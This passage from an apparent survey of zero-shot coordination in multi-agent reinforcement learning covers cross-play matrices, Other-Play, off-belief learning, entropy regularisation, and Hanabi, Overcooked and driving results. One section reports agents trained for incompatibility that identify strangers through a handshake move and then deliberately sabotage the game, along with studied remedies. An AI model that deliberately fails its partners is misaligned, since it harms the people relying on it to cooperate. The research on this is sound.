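Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul (2023), in *Generating Diverse Cooperative Agents by Learning Incompatible Policies*, prove that incompatible policies can't be similar, and conclude that training for incompatibility can produce different behaviour. Each agent in their population maximises its self-play score minus a multiple of its highest cross-play score with any other member. In a version of Overcooked with several recipes, one run produced eight agents whose preferred recipes ranged from chopped onion to a tomato and lettuce salad. Some agents shared a preference,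 though, with two preferring chopped lettuce and two preferring a tomato and carrot salad.

The algorithm in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, called CoMeDi, adds agents one at a time and leaves the earlier ones unchanged. The first learns by ordinary self-play. Each later agent πₙ learns by minimising

L(πₙ) = −J(πₙ, πₙ) + αJ(πₙ, π\*) − βJ_M(πₙ, π\*)

Here π\* is the earlier agent with which πₙ currently scores highest. The first term rewards πₙ for scoring highly with a copy of itself, and the second, weighted by α, penalises it for scoring highly with π\*. The third term, weighted by β, remedies a flaw in the first two.

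The case for the first two terms starts from the purpose of the collection. Let V(D) be the average score that a future partner gets with whichever agent in the collection D suits it best, and let p(πₙ) be the probability that the future partner plays like πₙ. Adding πₙ to the collection then guarantees

V(Dₙ) ≥ V(Dₙ₋₁) + p(πₙ) [J(πₙ, πₙ) − J(πₙ, π\*)]

The bracketed term is the gap between the new agent's self-play score and its best cross-play score. A large gap is valuable only if somebody might play like the new agent, but the training objective leaves out p(πₙ), the probability that somebody does.

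This omission does no harm in Blind Bandits, a game in which two players each choose left or right several times without seeing the other's choices. Many pairs of strategies lead to one reward and only one pair leads to another, so self-play nearly always finds the first. With three choices each, random play earns the first reward a quarter of the time and the second in one game out of 64. Subtracting the cross-play score cancels the value of the solution already found, and a second agent trained this way consistently found the rare one.

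### Recognising a stranger and failing

When agents can see what their partners do, there is an easier way to get a low cross-play score. Take the game of levers again, but with 20 rounds, one point for each match, and a view of the partner's previous pull. Suppose training produces these two agents:

| | Round 1 | Rounds 2–20 if the first pulls matched | Rounds 2–20 if they didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
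| P | lever 1 | lever 3 | lever 4 |
| Q | lever 2 | lever 3 | lever 5 |

P and Q each score 20 with a copy of themselves and 0 with each other. An agent that always pulls lever 1 and an agent that always pulls lever 2 would produce the same matrix. But P and Q both settle on lever 3 when playing with their copies, and if they also pulled it after a mismatch, they would score 19 together. Their first pull is a handshake, a move that reveals whether the partner is a copy, and if the handshake fails, they deliberately lose the game.

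None of this requires intent. P never sees a mismatch when it plays with its own copy, so its behaviour after a mismatch doesn't affect its self-play score, while the cross-play term rewards it for failing at that point. In their poster on the method, Charakorn and colleagues acknowledge that it gives agents an incentive to act adversarially towards partners that behave differently.

In *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* (2023), Cui, Lupu and colleagues measured how often this happens. They trained agents to be incompatible with one of four existing agents: Rank Bot, Clone Bot, Color Bot, which favours colour hints, and an agent trained by off-belief learning. In the simple method, an agent played three quarters of its training games with a copy of itself and a quarter with the existing agent, with the sign of the reward reversed in the games with the existing agent. They compared this method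 with their own, ADVERSITY, and counted sabotages, meaning plays of a card the agent could already tell wouldn't fit.

| | Simple method | ADVERSITY |
|---|---|---|
| Average score with own partner | 23.9 | 24.2 |
| Average score among the four new agents | 1.7 | 5.4 |
| Sabotages per game with the existing agent | 1.14 to 2.36 | 0.05 to 0.10 |
| Lives lost through the new agent's plays, out of 3 | 2.67 | 1.42 |

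Both methods gave a strong diagonal, with a proportional loss of 0.93 for the simple method and 0.78 for ADVERSITY, but their agents made bad plays at very different rates. Agents from the simple method also sabotaged games with partners they had never met in training, on average 1.57 times per game. ADVERSITY's rate was close to 0.057, the rate for ordinary off-belief agents playing with their own copies. Cui and colleagues attribute the ordinary agents' bad plays to mistakes and risky bets.

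The sabotaging agents may also have had distinct conventions. Cui and colleagues found that agents from both methods responded to hints differently from the agents they were trained to oppose. The simple method's matrix doesn't show how much, if at all, those differences alone would have lowered scores, because its agents also failed deliberately.

This flaw matters when the agents were trained using their cross-play scores, because the strong diagonal then partly measures how well the optimisation worked. It doesn't affect a matrix of ordinary self-play runs, because those agents never train with partners from other runs and so aren't rewarded for failing with them.

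### Making the partner impossible to identify

ADVERSITY builds on off-belief learning, in which an agent learns from imagined continuations of a game. At every move, the method randomly picks the imagined partner, which is either a copy of the agent or the existing agent with the reward reversed. It also draws imaginary hidden cards that fit how that partner plays. Because the choice of partner doesn't depend on the actual game, the agent can't tell from earlier moves whether it will be rewarded for success or failure.

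Cui and colleagues trained each agent in levels and reduced the share of reversed rewards to zero by the later levels. The final agents were still incompatible with the ones they had been trained to differ from, even though the later levels no longer rewarded incompatibility. This is good evidence that the method found a workable alternative and not just a way to fail.

Three separate ADVERSITY runs against Rank Bot produced agents that scored 24.09 with one another, almost as much as with their own partners. Rank Bot favours hints about rank, whereas the new agents consistently used colour hints to point out playable cards. With the simple method, agents from separate runs scored 0.64 together. ADVERSITY was much less consistent against Color Bot and the off-belief agent, where agents from separate runs scored 10.93 and 8.33 together.

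ADVERSITY needs hidden information that it can reinterpret, which Overcooked in its original form doesn't have. CoMeDi uses mixed-play instead. A mixed-play game works like this:

1. Pick a random moment in the game.
2. Until then, choose each player's action at every step from either the new agent πₙ or the earlier agent π\*, at random, and don't train on any of it.
3. From that moment on, let πₙ control both players, and train it to score as much as possible.

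In the lever game, P would now sometimes play with its own copy after a first round in which their levers didn't match. Pulling lever 4 would then lower P's score if the copy pulled lever 3, so P can no longer treat a mismatch as proof that its partner is a stranger.

*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* tests the remedy on a game called Balance Beam. Two players stand on a line of five positions and make two moves each, and every move must take them one or two positions left or right. They gain a point if they land on the same position, lose a little if they land apart, and lose more if either steps off the line. A perfect score is 2. The first agent behaved much like a hand-written player that prefers to go right, so a good second agent should work well with a player that prefers to go left.

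| Mixed-play weight β | With own partner | With first agent | Games with a step off the line | Perfect games with first agent | With left-preferring player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.616 | −0.392 | 16% | 0% | 1.128 |
| 0.25 | 1.808 | 0.096 | 0% | 0% | 1.272 |
| 0.5 | 2.000 | 0.200 | 0% | 0% | 1.384 |
| 1 | 1.904 | 0.632 | 0% | 24% | 1.232 |

Without mixed-play, the second agent stepped off the line in 16% of its games with the first. That setting also has the largest gap, 2.01, compared with 1.80 for the best agent, which has β = 0.5. Picking the most distinctive convention by the size of the gap would therefore select the agent that deliberately loses games. With too much mixed-play (β = 1), the second agent plays exactly like the first in about a quarter of their games.

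For Overcooked, the evidence is indirect. The researchers trained one agent to imitate eight CoMeDi agents and another to imitate eight agents trained without mixed-play. With 25 human players in Coordination Ring, the CoMeDi imitator scored 3.68 and the other agent scored 2.48. In simulations with two partners from other methods across five kitchens, the CoMeDi imitator did better in eight of ten comparisons. These results suggest that mixed-play produces more useful partners, but they don't measure how often those partners still throw games.

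Loo, Trivedi and Meghjani (2025) found in *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* that the mixing itself isn't essential. Their agents practise with copies of themselves, starting from simulated states that arise in games with strangers. This also limited sabotage, and it needed less training data. Gessler and colleagues used nearly the same technique to make ordinary self-play agents less brittle. This kind of practice therefore addresses both sabotage and brittleness, two of the rival explanations for a low cross-play score. If the score is still low afterwards, that is better evidence of a real conflict between conventions.

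Mixed-play works only if repeating the handshake lowers the score. If P could flash a light in every round without lowering its score, its copy could answer at once, even after a mismatched start. P could then cooperate with partners that answer and fail with the rest. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* acknowledges this loophole and suggests removing such signals from the game or penalizing their use.

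In 2025, *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* still described sabotage as an open problem, and cited both CoMeDi and ADVERSITY as methods whose agents show it. The paper proposes admitting only policies that are a best response to at least one possible partner. This rule excludes a player whose every action hurts the team, but alone it wouldn't exclude P. P is a best response to its own copy, because the two never reach the point where P fails. The full method also has agents practise a little with the partners they will later meet in evaluation, which gives P a reason to pull lever 3 after a mismatch.

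## What happens when training discourages arbitrary choices

If arbitrary choices during training cause a strong diagonal, discouraging them should raise the off-diagonal scores. Researchers have tried this in several ways. Other-Play penalises choices between options that differ only in name, off-belief learning fixes in advance how agents interpret past moves, and high entropy regularisation keeps agents from committing firmly to one option while they learn. Researchers designed these methods to produce better partners, but the results also test whether arbitrary choices cause the strong diagonal.

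### Symmetries and the cost of respecting them

A symmetry φ is a one-to-one relabelling of a task's states, observations and actions that leaves the task unchanged. Hu and colleagues express this as three conditions, which must hold for all states s and s′, actions a, observations o and players i:

P(φ(s′) | φ(s), φ(a)) = P(s′ | s, a)

R(φ(s′), φ(a), φ(s)) = R(s′, a, s)

O(φ(o) | φ(s), φ(a), i) = O(o | s, a, i)

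Here P is the probability of the next state, R the reward and O the probability of an observation. Treutlein and colleagues also require the relabelling to preserve the probabilities of the starting states. For Hanabi, *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) takes the symmetries to be the 120 ways of renaming the colours.

A symmetry can also relabel a policy. If τ is everything an agent has seen and done so far, the relabelled policy φ(π) satisfies

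φ(π)(φ(a) | φ(τ)) = π(a | τ)

A policy π is symmetry-equivariant if φ(π) = π for every symmetry φ of the task. For example, a Hanabi team that treats all colours alike is symmetry-equivariant. Otherwise the policy breaks a symmetry, as when a team uses red hints for the first card and yellow hints for the second.

Forkel and Foerster (2025), in *Entropy is all you need for Inter-Seed Cross-Play in Hanabi*, give a small example. Two players each choose one of three actions at the same time, and both receive the reward in the table:

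| | Partner chooses 1 | Partner chooses 2 | Partner chooses 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose 1 | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| Choose 2 | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| Choose 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Swapping the names of actions 1 and 2 for both players leaves the table unchanged, so the swap is a symmetry. The best self-play policies break this symmetry by having both partners always choose 1 or both always choose 2, which earns them 2. Two agents that settled on different actions earn −2. In a large population with half the runs on each action, an agent therefore averages 0 with partners from other runs.

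A symmetry-equivariant policy must give actions 1 and 2 the same probability. Suppose two players follow such a policy, and each chooses one of these two actions with total probability q. They earn 1 if either chooses action 3. Otherwise, the rewards of 2 and −2 average to zero. Their expected score is therefore 1 − q², which is highest when q = 0. If every agent in a population always chooses action 3, every cell of the cross-play matrix is 1. Compared with ordinary self-play, the diagonal is one point lower and the off-diagonal average is one point higher.

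The game of ten equal levers has no equivalent of action 3. A symmetry-equivariant agent can only pull a lever at random, so it scores 0.1 even with the partner it trained with. The gap between diagonal and off-diagonal scores closes only because the diagonal scores fall. The diagnosis therefore predicts higher off-diagonal scores only in tasks that have a good solution without arbitrary choices.

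### Other-Play

Ordinary self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂). Other-Play instead maximises the average score with a randomly relabelled partner:

J_OP(π) = the mean of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all symmetries φ

Hu and colleagues put this into practice by changing how each training game is presented:

1. Draw a random relabelling for each player, independently of the other.
2. Show each player the whole game through its own relabelling, and translate its actions back before they take effect.
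3. Update the policy from the shared reward, as in ordinary self-play.

In the three-action game, an agent that always chose action 1 would match its relabelled partner half the time and score 0 on average. Always choosing action 3 would score 1, so training favours it. In Hanabi, a hint that one player sees as red may look blue to the other, so a code in which red means something different from the other colours stops working.

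Relabelling both players in the same way never changes their score, so the Other-Play objective J_OP(π) equals the expected score of two agents that each follow an independently chosen relabelling of π. If training runs differ only in their labelling, Other-Play maximises their expected cross-play score, which the off-diagonal entries of the matrix estimate.

Hu and colleagues first tested Other-Play on the lever game with one 0.9 lever, where agents from different runs of ordinary self-play have an expected score of 0.11 when paired. The Other-Play agents chose the 0.9 lever, the only one without an equivalent, and scored 0.9 both with their own partners and with agents from other runs.

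The Hanabi experiments added Other-Play to the SAD agents whose cross-play score was 2.52. They also tested an auxiliary task that trains the network to predict whether a card in the agent's own hand is playable, discardable or unknown. Each row of the table below covers twelve agents.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
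| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| SAD with the auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

In the 2020 results, Other-Play alone raised the cross-play score by 12.80 points and lowered the self-play score by only 0.04. The agents evidently didn't need private colour codes to score highly, since they played almost as well without them.

As the diagnosis predicts, the agents' response tables no longer showed a separate secret meaning for each colour. The Other-Play agent with the highest cross-play score tended to use colour hints to protect a card or, combined with a later rank hint, to clarify what it was.

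The auxiliary task's benefit is harder to explain this way. The task raised the cross-play score by 15.13 points, more than Other-Play did, although it uses no symmetry and doesn't penalise private codes. Hu and colleagues suggest that it encourages agents to act on literal information and confident predictions. An agent that has learned to predict which cards are playable may have less need for a private code to convey this. The task also gives every run the same thing to predict, which could make their policies more similar, and better predictions might make agents less likely to blunder after an unexpected move. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

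Other-Play added 12.80 points for agents without the auxiliary task, but only 4.42 for agents that already had it. The second group could not have gained 12.80 points, because that would have raised their score above 30 and the maximum is 25. The two methods may also partly solve the same problem.

### Off-belief learning

Some arbitrary choices, such as whether a hint refers to the newest or the oldest card, don't break a symmetry, and Other-Play doesn't address them. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) handles them by controlling how agents interpret one another.

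Each level interprets past moves as if the previous level had made them. The first level, π₁, assumes they came from a fixed policy π₀, which usually picks moves at random. A random player has no reason for choosing one hint over another, so π₁ relies only on a hint's literal information. It can still give useful hints, because it learns assuming that both players will follow π₁ from then on. The second level assumes that π₁ made the past moves, so it can infer something from its partner's choice of hint.

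In turn-based games, a given π₀ leads to only one π₁ if training is exact. At the last move, the agent's beliefs follow from π₀, and those beliefs determine how good each action is. The same reasoning then applies to the move before, and so on back to the start. A fixed "temperature" setting turns the values of the actions into probabilities, so ties don't lead to different policies. The argument fails when players move simultaneously. In a single round of the lever game, there are no past moves to interpret, so off-belief learning is the same as self-play.

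In one small game, Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. She can leave a light on or off as a signal to Bob, give up 5 points to let him see the pet, or end the game for 1 point. Bob earns 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. In ten self-play runs, the agents used the light, but some pairs used "on" for a cat and others used it for a dog. The cross-play matrix therefore had 10s where two agents' conventions matched and −10s where they didn't. Agents trained with off-belief learning revealed the pet instead and scored 5 with every partner.

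In two-player Hanabi, with five runs per method and a score of 0 for losing all three lives, the results were:

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Other-Play with the auxiliary task | 24.14 | 21.77 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 |
| Level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 |
| Level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 |
| Level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 |

Without conventions, a level 1 team scores almost 21 points, and it knows the colour and rank of more than 60% of the cards it plays. The later levels gain about three more points by inferring more from hints. Each level builds on the one before in the same way in every run, so agents from different runs stay compatible even as their hints come to mean more.

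### High entropy regularisation

Other-Play needs a list of the task's symmetries, and off-belief learning needs a simulator that can replay the game with imaginary hands. Forkel and Foerster found that changing one setting in a standard self-play algorithm could make it do as well in Hanabi.

Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the available actions:

H = −Σ π(a) log π(a)

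A policy's entropy is zero when the agent always takes the same action and highest when all actions are equally likely. Many learning algorithms add a small entropy bonus, weighted by a coefficient α, so that agents keep exploring. Forkel and Foerster raised α to 0.05, from a typical value of 0.01. After training, the agents play greedily, always taking the most probable action.

The three-action game shows why this can help. In a game of one round, training with an entropy bonus settles where each action's probability is proportional to exp(Q(a)/α), and Q(a) is the action's expected reward with the current partner. Solving for the point where both players follow the same policy gives:

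| α | More likely of actions 1 and 2 | The other of the two | Action 3 | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 48% | 11% | 41% | 1 or 2, depending on the run |
| 1.2 | 28% | 28% | 44% | 3 |

At α = 1.0, if one player slightly prefers action 1, that action becomes better for the other player too, and the preference grows. At α = 1.2, the entropy bonus is strong enough to cancel the preference. The players still choose at random more often than they should, and average only 0.69 in training. Playing greedily removes the randomness and raises their score to 1.

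The expanded version of the paper, by Forkel and colleagues, proves a general theorem. It applies to policies that store a separate adjustable number for every action in every possible situation. For any task there is a finite threshold α′, and for every α above it:

- There is exactly one policy at which the training signal vanishes.
- This policy is symmetry-equivariant.
- Exact gradient ascent, in infinitely small steps, reaches it from any starting point.

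The proof begins with the case where only entropy counts, in which the only stopping point is the policy that chooses completely at random. When α is very large, the reward is a small disturbance that shifts this stopping point slightly without creating a second one nearby. The entropy bonus also pulls policies towards this region from any starting point, so there is only one stopping point. Relabelling a stopping point by a symmetry always gives a stopping point, so relabelling must leave this one unchanged.

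An earlier version of the theorem also covered training with noisy estimates and steps of ordinary size. Forkel and colleagues withdrew that part after finding a mistake in its proof, though they still conjecture that it is true. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly apply to neural networks trained on samples of games, and experiments are needed to find out whether the same thing happens there.

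It does in Hanabi. After choosing the coefficient, Forkel and colleagues trained new sets of four runs (five for the five-player game) to avoid reporting a lucky result. The next table gives the results for these new runs. The higher coefficient is 0.05, or 0.08 with five players.

| Players | α = 0.01: self-play | α = 0.01: cross-play | Higher α: self-play | Higher α: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
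| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

The two-player score leaves little room for improvement. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) points out that some shuffles of the deck make 25 points impossible, so no policy can average 25. The size of the improvement with two players is less certain, because another set of four runs with α = 0.01 already scored 22.78 in cross-play. With three or four players, the same algorithm went from almost complete failure in cross-play to almost no loss compared with self-play.

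Other settings besides entropy also affect whether separate runs are compatible. The algorithm uses a critic, a network that predicts future rewards, and a setting called λ controls how heavily training relies on those predictions. With α = 0.05 and λ = 0.9, one set of two-player runs scored 24.47 in self-play and 24.48 in cross-play. With λ = 0.5, which makes training rely more on the critic, the scores were 24.43 in self-play and 7.94 in cross-play. Forkel and colleagues suggest that a critic whose errors favour one of several equivalent options can push the policy towards that option. Networks without a memory of earlier turns also needed much higher entropy before their runs became compatible.

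In Overcooked, self-play and cross-play scores for greedy agents also met as α rose, and in some kitchens cross-play kept improving up to α = 0.5. In the nine-card version of Yokai, the gap closed only when α was so high that the agents could no longer learn the game properly. More moderate settings still helped. Chirra and colleagues reproduce these scores for the version with perfect memory:

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
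|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 7.5 | 1.6 |
| High entropy | 7.5 | 4.1 |
| Other-Play | 6.6 | 4.8 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 4.5 | 2.8 |

All three methods raised the cross-play score, but each left a gap of at least 1.7 points.

### Arbitrary choices that survive

Conventions could still explain a remaining gap, because each method leaves some arbitrary choices in place. Hu and colleagues found that the worst partner of their best SAD agent with Other-Play used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". Renaming the colours doesn't change this rule, so Other-Play doesn't penalise it, but a partner that takes a colour hint as a warning to save a card will still misunderstand the hint.

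Treutlein and colleagues showed that the problem can remain even when the symmetries are well chosen. In their game, two players choose between two levers in each of two rounds. They earn 1 if they match and lose 1 if they don't. Each player sees what the other chose before the second round. Under Other-Play, they can match only by luck in the first round. If they match, they can match again by both repeating their choice or both switching. If they don't, they can only choose at random again.

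Both "repeat" and "switch" are optimal under Other-Play, with an expected score of ½. The first round is worth 0 on average, and half the time the players match, which lets them win the second. But if one player repeats after a match and the other switches, they lose the second round after every match, and the expected score is −½. Other-Play learned both policies about equally often in the experiments, so its matrix again showed incompatible groups. With equal numbers of each policy, the expected score between runs is 0. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the gap of more than 8 points for SAD with Other-Play may have a similar cause.

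Treutlein and colleagues also found a remedy, in which each designer trains up to 32 policies and keeps the one that scores highest under an agreed tie-breaking function. In the experiments, this function was a neural network with random weights, generated from a seed that all designers shared. Cross-play scores rose almost to the best possible level, and they proved that the method is optimal when designers can share an algorithm but not the names of actions.

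They nevertheless rejected tie-breaking with a random network as a solution to zero-shot coordination, because agreeing on the network is itself an arbitrary convention. A shared preference for simple strategies would be more acceptable, and could favour repeating a successful choice. In another of their games, though, every policy that is optimal under Other-Play makes one particular player change levers after a mismatch. They would prefer both players to choose at random, but no tie-breaking rule can select that policy because Other-Play never learns it.

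High entropy causes a different problem in the cat and dog game when Alice loses 8 points for revealing the pet. Revealing it would earn 2 points if Bob guesses correctly, compared with 1 for bailing out. But if Bob sometimes guesses wrongly, revealing is better than bailing out only if he is right more than 95% of the time. He is less reliable than that at the entropy levels needed to prevent a private code, so Alice learns to bail out. If she loses only 3 points for revealing the pet, Bob needs to be right just over 70% of the time, and a range of entropy coefficients produces the best symmetry-equivariant policy.

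Playing greedily can also miss the best option. Suppose two players earn 3 if they both choose action 1 or both choose action 2. They earn 2 if they both choose action 3, and nothing otherwise. With high entropy, actions 1 and 2 remain tied as the most probable. Greedy players choose between them at random and average 1.5, although always choosing action 3 would earn 2.

Some tasks can't be solved by removing arbitrary choices. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* describes a game in which two agents must pick the same one of five cards. Agents trained with Other-Play did no better than chance, even with their own training partners, so the matrix is even because no pair can coordinate. The paper's method lets each agent see where its partner is attending and trains the two to focus on the same card. It scored 0.87 in self-play and 0.82 in cross-play.

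These limits make the diagnosis difficult to refute. Higher cross-play scores would support it, but if scores don't rise, someone can always blame arbitrary choices that the method missed. To weaken that explanation, researchers would have to look for those choices in the agents' behaviour and not find them.

### How strong the causal evidence is

The lever game gives the clearest support because only arbitrary choices could have caused agents from different training runs to score worse together than agents from the same run. Its players observe nothing before choosing, so an unfamiliar partner can't lead them into an unfamiliar situation, and pulling a lever takes no skill. When Other-Play removes the advantage of an arbitrary choice, the expected score for agents from different runs rises from 0.11 to 0.9.

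In the card game, the researchers kept the shared attention and removed only Other-Play's relabelling during training. The strong diagonal came back, with agents scoring perfectly with their own partners but no better than chance with others. These agents could have used attention to coordinate with strangers, but they learned private rules instead.

In Hanabi the case is strong but less clean, because the training methods do more than discourage arbitrary choices. An agent trained with Other-Play practises with a partner whose colour habits vary from game to game. High entropy makes agents try more actions and so reach more situations, as Forkel and Foerster note. Either effect could make an agent less brittle. The evidence still favours conventions as the main cause, because the response tables changed along with the scores, and because off-belief learning, which works by fixing the meaning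 of moves, also nearly closed the gap.

Raising cross-play scores by discouraging arbitrary choices doesn't by itself show that those choices caused the low scores. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) raised cross-play scores without discouraging arbitrary choices. Their task has four agents start in the middle of a grid and reach four different goals, which they can divide among themselves in 24 ways. Agents trained by ordinary self-play scored 990 with their own partners and 77 in cross-play. Kang and colleagues trained agents with partners that learned to avoid various places on the grid, and so took different routes. These agents scored 982 with their own partners and 957 in cross-play. They had apparently learned to cope with several conventions instead of avoiding them.

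For Overcooked, the evidence that arbitrary choices are to blame is much weaker. Ordinary Overcooked improved greatly when Gessler and colleagues gave agents practice in unfamiliar situations, so the benefit of high entropy there could come from wider practice. In OvercookedV2, their version of Other-Play swapped the names of ingredients. The cross-play scores that Chirra and colleagues reproduce allow a comparison of the two treatments:

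| Layout | Ordinary self-play | Practice in unfamiliar situations | Other-Play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demo Cook Simple | 36 | 112 | 47 |
| Demo Cook Wide | 40 | 60 | 62 |
| Grounded Coordination Simple | −55 | −17 | 4 |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | −12 | −16 | −9 |
| Test-Time Simple | −81 | −55 | −3 |
| Test-Time Wide | −30 | −12 | −11 |

Other-Play raised cross-play scores and lowered self-play scores on all six layouts, but gaps of at least 100 points remained between the two. Practice helped far more than Other-Play on Demo Cook Simple, while Other-Play did better on Grounded Coordination Simple and Test-Time Simple, where private signals are more likely to be a problem. Two cooks who do nothing score 0, so a rise from −81 to −3 may only mean that the agents deliver fewer wrong dishes.

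Swapping ingredient names may also have been too narrow a change. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* repeated the experiment on Demo Cook Simple with a view of the kitchen centred on each agent, and Other-Play's cross-play score rose from 47 to 117. The paper suggests that the original view had let agents form conventions about fixed positions in the kitchen. But ordinary self-play scored 104 with the new view, and Other-Play's extra 13 points could be due to chance, so the change of view accounts for most of the improvement on this layout.

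## What an even matrix shows, from random seeds to people

Low scores between training runs are some evidence of private conventions. But a cross-play matrix pairs agents only with one another, so high scores don't show that they can work with anyone else. The matrix can't detect a habit that all of the agents share, even one that would fail with every other partner.

Suppose that partners succeed only if they follow the same convention. Each training run settles on convention k with probability pₖ, and a partner from outside follows it with probability qₖ. The chances of success are then

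Two runs: Σ pₖ²

A run and an outsider: Σ pₖqₖ

In an even matrix the first sum is close to 1, so nearly every run must have settled on the same convention. This doesn't constrain the q's. In the game of ten equal levers, a quirk in the code might steer every run to lever 1. Every cell of the matrix would then contain a 1, but a person who picked a lever at random would match these agents only one time in ten.

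Pulling lever 1 would still be a convention, because another lever would have worked just as well. But the choice of lever 1 is an accident of how somebody wrote the code, so running the code again with new seeds doesn't change it.

### The Rainbow agents in Hanabi

Something like this seems to have happened in Hanabi. Bard and colleagues had noticed that separate runs of a learning algorithm called Rainbow often ended in similar policies that worked well together, but they gave no figures. Canaan and colleagues trained five Rainbow agents by self-play and paired them with one another. They then paired them with the seven hand-written agents described earlier, of which the table shows the five competent ones:

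| | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 | R5 | IGGI | Internal | Outer | VDB | Piers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 17.79 | 19.01 | 18.30 | 19.11 | 18.93 | 4.03 | 3.80 | 4.28 | 5.98 | 7.71 |
| R2 | 19.01 | 18.95 | 18.31 | 19.22 | 18.49 | 4.08 | 3.76 | 7.05 | 8.94 | 8.83 |
| R3 | 18.30 | 18.31 | 18.13 | 19.33 | 18.74 | 3.64 | 2.44 | 5.99 | 8.00 | 7.74 |
| R4 | 19.11 | 19.22 | 19.33 | 19.19 | 18.53 | 4.76 | 3.37 | 5.63 | 8.07 | 8.35 |
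| R5 | 18.93 | 18.49 | 18.74 | 18.53 | 18.70 | 4.51 | 3.65 | 5.56 | 8.62 | 8.03 |

The Rainbow agents average 18.6 with their own copies and 18.8 with one another. R1, which had the least training, does better with each of the other four than with itself. Canaan and colleagues thought the agents might be relying on the literal content of hints instead of arbitrary conventions. If so, they should have played well with the hand-written agents, which mostly rely on literal content too.

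The Rainbow agents averaged between 3.7 and 4.7 points when paired with the seven hand-written agents, while the hand-written agents averaged 10.4 with their own copies. Both figures include Flawed and LegalRandom, which score almost nothing with any partner. With only the five competent hand-written agents, the Rainbow agents averaged between 5.2 and 6.5, compared with 14.6 for those five with their own copies.

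Canaan and colleagues trained another network of the same design with all seven hand-written agents as partners. It averaged 10.38 with them, about what those agents score with copies of themselves. So the self-play agents scored poorly because of what they had learned, rather than because of a limit in the design.

The agents may have learned such similar things because they were limited in what they could learn. Rainbow estimates how many points each possible action will lead to. In this version, the network sees the current state of the game, including what past hints revealed about each card, but has no record of who did what before the last action, so it can't use a convention that depends on a long sequence of moves. It also trained for only 38 to 55 million steps, whereas the actor-critic agents that played so badly with each other in Bard and colleagues' matrix trained for billions.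 With fewer conventions available and little time to refine them, all five runs may have learned the same simple one. Canaan and colleagues say longer training might eventually improve self-play but worsen play with others.

A lack of memory isn't enough to make runs agree, though. Forkel and colleagues found that their networks without memory needed more entropy than the others before separate runs became compatible. They used a different learning algorithm, so their result doesn't contradict the one for Rainbow, but the explanation for Rainbow remains a conjecture.

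The shared convention is also unclear. The Rainbow agents tended to hint at playable cards, and they scored best with VDB and Piers, the two competent partners that take risks. IGGI, Internal and Outer don't take risks, so a misleading hint can't make them lose a life. Something else must explain the very low scores with these three. The Rainbow agents may have misread their partners' hints and lost the lives themselves, or they may have given hints too vague for such cautious partners to act on. Canaan and colleagues left this question for later work.

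### When partners hardly depend on each other

Agents from different runs may also do well together because the task needs little coordination. This is probably why changing partners made no difference in Gathering, where each agent can pick apples alone. Pairing the agents with a useless partner is a simple way to check. The Rainbow agents scored 0.00 with LegalRandom, so they depend on their partners. If agents in another task did nearly as well with a useless partner as with their own, an even matrix for that task would show very little about coordination.

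The results for the driving agents in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* are harder to interpret. Each agent starts from a policy that imitates recorded human drivers in one city, such as Boston. It then practises by self-play on a simulated map of another city, such as Singapore, with a penalty for straying too far from the original policy. The researchers did this with five seeds and compared the agents at many stages of training. For agents that started with Boston and practised on Singapore, the success rates in self-play and cross-play never differed by more than 0.3 percentage points, and both were 94.3% at the most successful stage. For two other pairs of cities, the largest difference was 0.5 points.

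The researchers attribute this to the shared starting policy and the penalty, which keep every run close to the same human style of driving. If they are right, the runs agree because they all began self-play with the same conventions. For example, recorded drivers and lane directions already determine which side of the road to use, so self-play does not have to establish it. In another test in the study, a policy trained only to imitate drivers in Singapore, where traffic keeps left, also kept left in a simulation of Boston. One car drifted into the oncoming lane and hit another head-on. Five agents with this habit could have an even matrix in Singapore and still be dangerous in Boston.

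The roads in the tests were also rather empty. The typical Singapore scene began with three vehicles, only half of them moving, and about 27 metres between a vehicle and its nearest neighbour. A trial lasted nine seconds. After self-play, 7.7% of trials failed, but only 0.7% both failed and included a collision. Most of the other failures ran out of time. If clashing habits doubled the number of failures with collisions, the success rate would fall by less than one percentage point, which is no more than the usual variation between seeds. The matrix is therefore good evidence that changing partners did little harm on these roads, but it is weak evidence about busy junctions and no evidence about agents that start self-play from random weights.

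The researchers also let one trained car drive among vehicles that repeated the recorded movements of human drivers. Its success rate was lower than in self-play but still far higher than before self-play training. They attribute the drop to a loss of conventions, since a merge that relies on the other car giving way will fail if it doesn't. But a replayed car can't give way, whereas a human driver might have braked, so this test may underestimate how well the agents would do among people.

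### Other implementations and other algorithms

Changing only a program's random seed captures none of the choices that independent designers make in their own code. Wolski and colleagues therefore varied the implementation of Other-Play, which trains agents with randomly relabelled partners, and tested the resulting agents on Yokai.

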